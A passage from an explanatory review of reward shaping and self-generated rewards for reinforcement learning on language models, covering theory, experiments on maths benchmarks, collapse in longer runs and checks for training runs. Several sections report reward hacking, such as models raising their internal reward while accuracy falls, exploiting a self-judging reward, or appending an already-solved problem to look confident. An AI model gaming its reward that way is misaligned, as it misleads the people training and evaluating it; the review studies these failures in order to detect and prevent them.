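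*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the corrections, along with PIES, which shrinks the bonus to zero before training ends, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. None of these methods did better than plain RND, which has no guarantee. The paper's new method, ADOPS, did better by changing the bonus only where it would alter which action is best. The exact version of ADOPS requires the optimal action values, which training is supposed to find, so in practice it uses neural network estimates.

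*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of dynamic shaping methods and concludes that the relationship between a reward's rate of change and the learner's stability is still unresolved.

### Bonuses that run out

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking back all the added reward at the end of an episode, because what the learner has found out is still useful in the next one. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose state includes everything the learner has observed since training began, so a potential can measure how much the learner knows.

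They prove that potentials of this kind preserve the best learning algorithm, meaning the one with the highest expected return while it is still exploring. For the policy that an algorithm eventually learns, they also require the potential to be bounded and never fall. Over one episode, the bonuses cancel except for the potential at the end, which the policy can still affect. But a bounded potential that never falls must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the bonus can't favour a policy that is much worse at the task.

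In one experiment, a learner chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the bonus used the number of different levers tried so far as its potential, the learner explored more than it did without a bonus and then settled on the right lever. A bonus for the entropy of its last ten choices made it keep switching between that lever and others.

Another test used Mountain Car, in which a car must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. A direct reward for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the car to avoid the goal. Using the current distance as a potential preserved the optimal policy but didn't help learning. Using the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner.

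The same idea can deal with the noisy television problem. Lidayan and colleagues propose using a prediction model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions as the potential. An agent can't keep raising that accuracy forever by watching random channels.

A bonus for the policy's current entropy or log-likelihood does not meet their condition, because both quantities can rise and fall.

### A preserved optimum that training can miss

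Suppose developers add $\tau\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to the task reward, with $\tau>0$. The expected bonus is zero for a deterministic policy and negative for any other, so the task's best deterministic policy remains globally optimal for every $\tau$, as in the two-state problem.

Take two actions with task rewards of 1 and 0, and let $\tau=0.5$. If $p$ is the probability of the good action, the objective and its slope are

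$$J(p)=p+0.5\,[\,p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\,],\qquad J'(p)=1+0.5\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The slope is zero at $p=1/(1+e^2)=0.119$. Because $J$ is convex, this point is a minimum.

| $p$ | Good action, with bonus | Bad action, with bonus | $J(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-\infty$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.151 | −0.053 | −0.0625 |
| 0.119 | −0.063 | −0.063 | −0.0635 |
| 0.3 | 0.398 | −0.178 | −0.0054 |
| 1 | 1 | $-\infty$ | 1 |

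At $p=0.1$, the good action is so unlikely that its negative bonus outweighs its task reward, and the bad action earns more in total. Small gradient steps therefore lower $p$ towards 0. The objective rises from $-0.0625$ to 0 while the task reward falls from 0.1 to 0. Without the bonus, the same training would end on the good action. Removing a stop-gradient wouldn't help, because the gradient of the reward itself averages to zero for this bonus.

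Gradient domination fails here. It would imply that the policy at $p=0.119$ is optimal, since the gradient there is zero, but this policy is the worst and falls 1.06 short of the best.

An entropy bonus of the same size, $-0.5\log\pi(a)$, moves the optimum to $p=0.881$, but gradient ascent reaches this new optimum from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. For a model that starts at $p=0.1$, the entropy bonus gives a much better result than the bonus that preserves the original optimum.

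The threshold $1/(1+e^{1/\tau})$ depends strongly on the weight $\tau$. It is about 0.00005 for $\tau=0.1$, 0.27 for $\tau=1$ and 0.38 for $\tau=2$. Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some prompts falls. If half of a model's prompts start at $p=0.6$ and half at $p=0.1$, and training affects each prompt independently, average accuracy rises from 35% to 50% with $\tau=0.5$. The task reward alone would raise it to 100%.

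Long answers need a much smaller weight $\tau$. With natural policy gradient, training converges to the answer with the highest initial value of $r(y)+\tau\log\pi(y)$. Suppose a correct answer has 300 tokens, each with probability 0.95, and a wrong answer of a few words has probability 0.01. Their log-likelihoods are $-15.4$ and $-4.6$, so training converges to the correct answer only if $\tau$ is below about 0.093.

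Fading the bonus out, as PIES does, may come too late. If $p$ has fallen to 0.001 by the time the bonus disappears, the model samples the good action once in 1,000 tries instead of once in ten. Adding the bonus only after the task reward has raised $p$ above 0.119 avoids the wrong outcome, but the bonus still slows learning until $p$ reaches one half and speeds it up only after that. Compared with the gradient from the task reward alone, the combined gradient is 58% as large at $p=0.3$ and about twice as large at $p=0.9$.

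## What training runs on language models show

Developers have tested self-generated rewards mostly on mathematics problems, where they can check the answers afterwards. Accuracy rises early in almost all of these experiments. The size and duration of the rise depend on the model, the reward and the length of the run.

### Reported gains

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tests Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the reward, by training models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset with a small KL penalty. The table compares this with training on correct answers, showing accuracy in per cent on mathematics problems outside the training set.

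| Model | Untrained | Self-certainty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

The smallest model's jump probably came mostly from learning to write coherent answers during training, and had little to do with mathematics. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved only 0.2% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K.

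Training on mathematics also raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers left it at 8.5%. But this gain depended on the weight of the KL penalty. With a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.005, the score was 9.0%.

The Intuitor paper also reports results from combining the two rewards, self-certainty and correct answers. An equal mix did no better on MATH500 than correct answers alone (63.2% against 63.6%). Training for one pass through the data with self-certainty and then one with correct answers reached 67.2%, against 64.4% for two passes with correct answers.

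Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT, their entropy reward, on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. On every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. They also tried other rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including one for putting the answer in the required format and one decided by a coin toss.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
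|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| coin toss | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Intuitor | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| TTRL | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Assigning rewards at random produces about a third of RENT's average gain. RENT's lead over TTRL comes from AIME, where the 9.8-point difference amounts to about three of only 30 questions. On the other four benchmarks, TTRL is slightly ahead on average.

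The best evidence that RENT does more than fix formatting comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, where training and test questions were separate. RENT raised accuracy from 38.1% to 49.2%, while the format reward alone raised it to only 39.3%.

TTRL can make a model's single answers more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the majority of 1,024 votes per question from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL training on the same questions, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. They say the benchmark is AIME 2024, but the untrained models' scores are close to those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC and far above those for AIME.

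### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards, some deliberately useless. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH500 was 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| correct answers | 29.1 |
| majority vote of the untrained model | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| coin toss | 21.4 |
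| required format | 13.8 |

Majority voting beats the coin-toss reward by only 5.7 points, so the second row alone is weak evidence that majority voting can nearly replace an answer key.

On Llama and OLMo models, the useless rewards usually gave no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It helped the Qwen models but often did not help the others.

A reward decided by coin toss can still change a model trained with GRPO, because GRPO clips its updates to limit how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the expected policy gradient for a reward independent of the answer is the average reward times the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero. Shao and colleagues show that clipping makes the expected update nonzero and favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. When they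 removed the clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

Whether this helps depends on what the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training with rewards set by coin toss raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues got much of the gain without training by making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python, which raised accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

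Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains or none. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that useless rewards make Qwen2.5 recall memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, fit this account because rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

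Neither explanation accounts for all the results. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), useless rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle even though it almost never wrote code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* suggests the strength of the starting model as another possible explanation, but treats the question as open.

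*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) weakens the view that only Qwen models respond to random rewards. It describes an OLMo-2 model trained with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the prompt contained only random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training questions had no content, so the model can't have learned mathematics from them. The updates must have changed how it responds to an instruction.

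Intuitor's developers found that random rewards can also do harm, severely damaging Qwen2.5-3B in a chat format. A run with random rewards is therefore worth including for each model and prompt format, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a control.

### Rise and fall in longer runs

Many of the reported gains come from very short training runs. Li and colleagues trained with RLSC for 10 or 20 steps. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful gains within 10 steps and warns that reducing entropy further may harm reasoning.

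He et al. trained for longer, starting from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and using DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The reward was a majority vote over eight answers. For comparison, they trained the same model on correct answers. They tested both models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 answers per question.

At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the run with correct answers on all three tests. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Its "reward accuracy" also fell. This is the share of sampled answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the answer key. The model was therefore earning more and more reward for wrong answers.

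They varied four settings to see whether better tuning would prevent the fall:

- **Number of votes.** With 32 votes per question the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted a full pass through the data. More votes identify the majority more reliably, but they also speed up convergence towards it.
- **Updates per batch.** Making many small updates on one batch of answers led to collapse within 20 steps. Most of those updates used answers and rewards from an older version of the policy. A single update per batch was the most stable choice.
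- **Sampling temperature.** For majority voting, 1.0 worked best. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak.
- **KL penalty.** A weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

He and colleagues suggest that the penalty and the reward pull the model back and forth. The penalty's weight was also only 0.005, too small to keep the model from becoming deterministic. Even with the reference held at the original model, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/0.005}=e^{200}$.

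Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that the rise and fall is universal and that collapse is inevitable, but their own experiments include exceptions. Training on self-certainty stayed stable at every number of samples they tried, but improved the model little. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout majority-vote training, while the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200.

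Intuitor's developers also report that self-certainty held its peak over two passes through their data while an entropy reward declined. Two passes were only about 117 updates, so the result doesn't show what happens in a much longer run. The step counts are also not directly comparable with those of He and colleagues, because Intuitor's developers used a learning rate 30 times as high.

### How each reward fails

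He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning each separately. They took two of these, average log-likelihood and negative token entropy, from EM-RL.

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| self-certainty | slow decline | pushes less hard towards the likeliest token |
| majority vote | slow decline | scores only the final answer, not the wording |
| sequence probability | very short answers | every extra token lowers the product |
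| average log-likelihood | repetition | predictable tokens raise the average |
| negative token entropy | repetition | predictable tokens lower the average entropy |

The Intuitor paper reports similar failures. With the summed log-likelihood as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped. With the average log-likelihood, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote ever longer answers. An entropy reward made the same model repeat a single character whatever the prompt.

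Using self-certainty directly as a differentiable loss follows only the reward-gradient term, which the usual update drops. In one experiment, this made accuracy rise at first and then collapse, whereas training with the policy-gradient term alone was stable. With the direct loss, the model can raise its confidence at every token without choosing better answers. Restoring the dropped term makes the update match the stated objective, but that may not be an improvement for an objective like self-certainty.

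### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500. Each run lasted 100 updates and used the average log-likelihood as the reward. They then checked the model's greedy answer, which it gives by always picking the most likely next token.

In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. In the two runs where the greedy answer changed from wrong to right, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct during training. In the one run where it changed from right to wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong.

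Training on one problem can also change the answers to others. He et al. trained the model, one at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and tested it on two others. Both test answers went from wrong to right. Training directly on these two problems had also improved their answers, so the model was already close to solving them. Two favourable cases cannot show how often such training would make a correct answer wrong.

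### Small datasets

Collapse also depends on how many problems the model sees. He et al. drew subsets of DAPO-17k and trained for 600 steps on each, with majority votes as the reward. With 32 or 128 problems, performance remained stable. With 512 or more, the reward rose while true accuracy fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the runs with 32 never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

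They attribute this to how far the model moves during training. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and on 512 problems it was about twice as large. The model seems to memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere.

This makes test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, a more promising use. Majority-vote training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse.

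In an extreme version of the experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was initially wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was still wrong and the model was converging on them, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. Correct votes can't explain this improvement. It resembles the 24.1-point gain that Shao and colleagues got from rewarding wrong answers, and it may have a similar cause.

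But the training made things worse for someone who needs answers to those 32 problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reports that, on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct learned to solve some problems that its first majority vote had got wrong and stopped solving others that the vote had got right. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and penalizing answers that are probably wrong.

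### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

He et al. use the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on correct answers. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% in a majority-vote run. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training. The step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's accuracy with one attempt and with 256.

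Settings chosen to cause early collapse sped up the test. The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the whole comparison took 1.19 billion tokens, against 6.66 billion for training all seven on correct answers.

The claim that the method needs no correct answers holds only for the training. Finding the step requires an answer key, because reward accuracy is measured by comparing each vote with the key. The evidence also comes from only seven models, three of which collapsed within eight steps of each other.

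### Rewards with an outside reference

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the log-likelihood of a reference answer with other rewards on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters. They trained on MATH and on DeepScaleR, a set of about 39,000 problems with short answers. The table gives percentage accuracy for greedy answers, with accuracy for randomly sampled answers in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Untrained | Correct-answer reward | Log-likelihood | Probability (VeriFree) |
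|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 (10.8) | 42.7 (41.4) | 43.3 (34.7) | 44.2 (41.4) |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 (16.6) | 55.9 (55.4) | 56.8 (44.2) | 56.5 (53.3) |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 (5.2) | 28.6 (28.5) | 32.4 (18.0) | 31.8 (28.5) |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 (11.0) | 38.3 (38.6) | 37.9 (25.8) | 38.7 (36.8) |

All three rewards work about equally well when answers are decoded greedily, but the log-likelihood reward is clearly worse when answers are sampled. It penalizes confident mistakes severely, so the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer. For Qwen on MATH, the geometric mean probability of a reference-answer token was 0.65 after training with this reward and 0.12 after training on correctness. Rewarding a model for the log-likelihood of its own answers instead makes it concentrate probability on fewer answers.

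The results are less encouraging for long answers. On a set of mathematical proofs, the Llama model learned almost nothing from the probability reward, as expected for answers of that length. Training with the log-likelihood reward did as well as supervised training on the reference proofs, but only because the model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, which made the two methods practically the same.

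Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with higher log-likelihoods in the untrained models, which would explain the initial push toward shorter reasoning. On short-answer problems, the reasoning also shrank at first but then recovered. On proofs, a stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made predictions worse. The researchers note that JEPO has beaten supervised training on long answers in runs about ten times as long.

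Self-verification uses a different kind of outside reference. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles from the Countdown task, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each model proposed a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct, and this judgement was used as the reward.

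Both models reached higher accuracy than they did with average log-likelihood as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge's mistakes, then recovered and settled above 0.5. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy and rose to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, but the verdict comes from the model being trained, so it can change for the same solution after an update. Arithmetic determines the correct verdict, but the model can still give the wrong one. For Countdown, a program that evaluates the expression would provide a fixed reward and is easy to write.

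### Where the runs and the theory part ways

A falling test score doesn't contradict any of the convergence theorems, because they are about the reward, which did keep rising, and not about correct answers. But the theorems treat each prompt separately, and that approach cannot explain two of the results for majority voting.

If training only sharpened the model's distribution for each question, its final accuracy would equal the share of questions whose majority answer was right at the start. TTRL took Qwen2.5-Math-7B 17 points above that level. In the longer runs, several models ended far below it. Reward accuracy can fall under 1% only if nearly every answer is wrong but matches the majority, even on questions the model once answered correctly. Because the same parameters are used for every question, training on some questions must have changed the answers to others, raising accuracy in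 the TTRL run and lowering it in the longer runs.

The runs also do not show that the reward's dependence on the policy causes the collapse. In the Intuitor experiments, the model did worse when a frozen copy computed self-certainty than when the reward changed with the policy. Around step 100, the policy trained with the frozen copy learned to append a second problem that it had already solved, which raised the average confidence of the answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed, while the run with the changing reward remained stable.

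Most of these models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematics problems with short answers. Larger models may behave differently, but not necessarily better. In both of He and colleagues' size comparisons, the larger model collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart.

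### Checks for a training run

The most useful check is done before training. It samples several responses to each of a few hundred questions with known answers, computes the reward for every response, and compares the model's average accuracy with the share of questions on which the highest-reward response is correct. If average accuracy is 40% and the highest-reward response is correct on 55% of questions, sharpening should help. If that share is only 35%, sharpening will probably do harm. Rewards have to be compared within each question, not pooled across easy and hard ones.

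Two short pilot runs, one with random rewards and one with rewards for formatting alone, show how much a model can improve without any information about correctness. Repeating the experiment on a second model family guards against results that are specific to one model.

During training, the internal reward should be plotted next to accuracy on held-out labelled questions. The clearest sign of trouble is a reward that rises while accuracy falls. The labelled set must be large enough to show a fall. At 70% accuracy, with one answer per question, the standard error is about 2 points for 500 questions and about 8 points for 30. Sampling each question many times reduces the noise but doesn't make 30 questions representative.

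Other measurements can give earlier warning or show what has gone wrong:

- **Entropy** falls in successful runs too, so a low value alone proves little. In the runs of He and colleagues it fell faster with majority votes than with correct answers, which makes a run on correct answers a useful comparison.
- **Length** can change in either direction, depending on the reward. The length of the reasoning needs its own curve, since it can vanish while the score improves.
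- **Repetition** shows up as a rising share of repeated phrases. Reading a few responses at each checkpoint also catches tricks that no standard measure covers, such as the appended solved problem.
- **Identical answers to different questions** suggest that the model has found an answer that earns the reward everywhere.

Filtering questions by entropy, as in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, doesn't replace the labelled set, because a model can be moderately confident and wrong.

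The stopping rule should be fixed before the run starts. A set number of steps won't carry over from one model to another, since collapse came anywhere from step 14 to about step 1,000. It is better to test at regular intervals, for example every 20 steps, stop after three tests in a row without improvement, and keep the best checkpoint. Choosing the best of many checkpoints favours lucky scores, so the reported accuracy should come from a third set of questions that wasn't used for training or for deciding when to stop.
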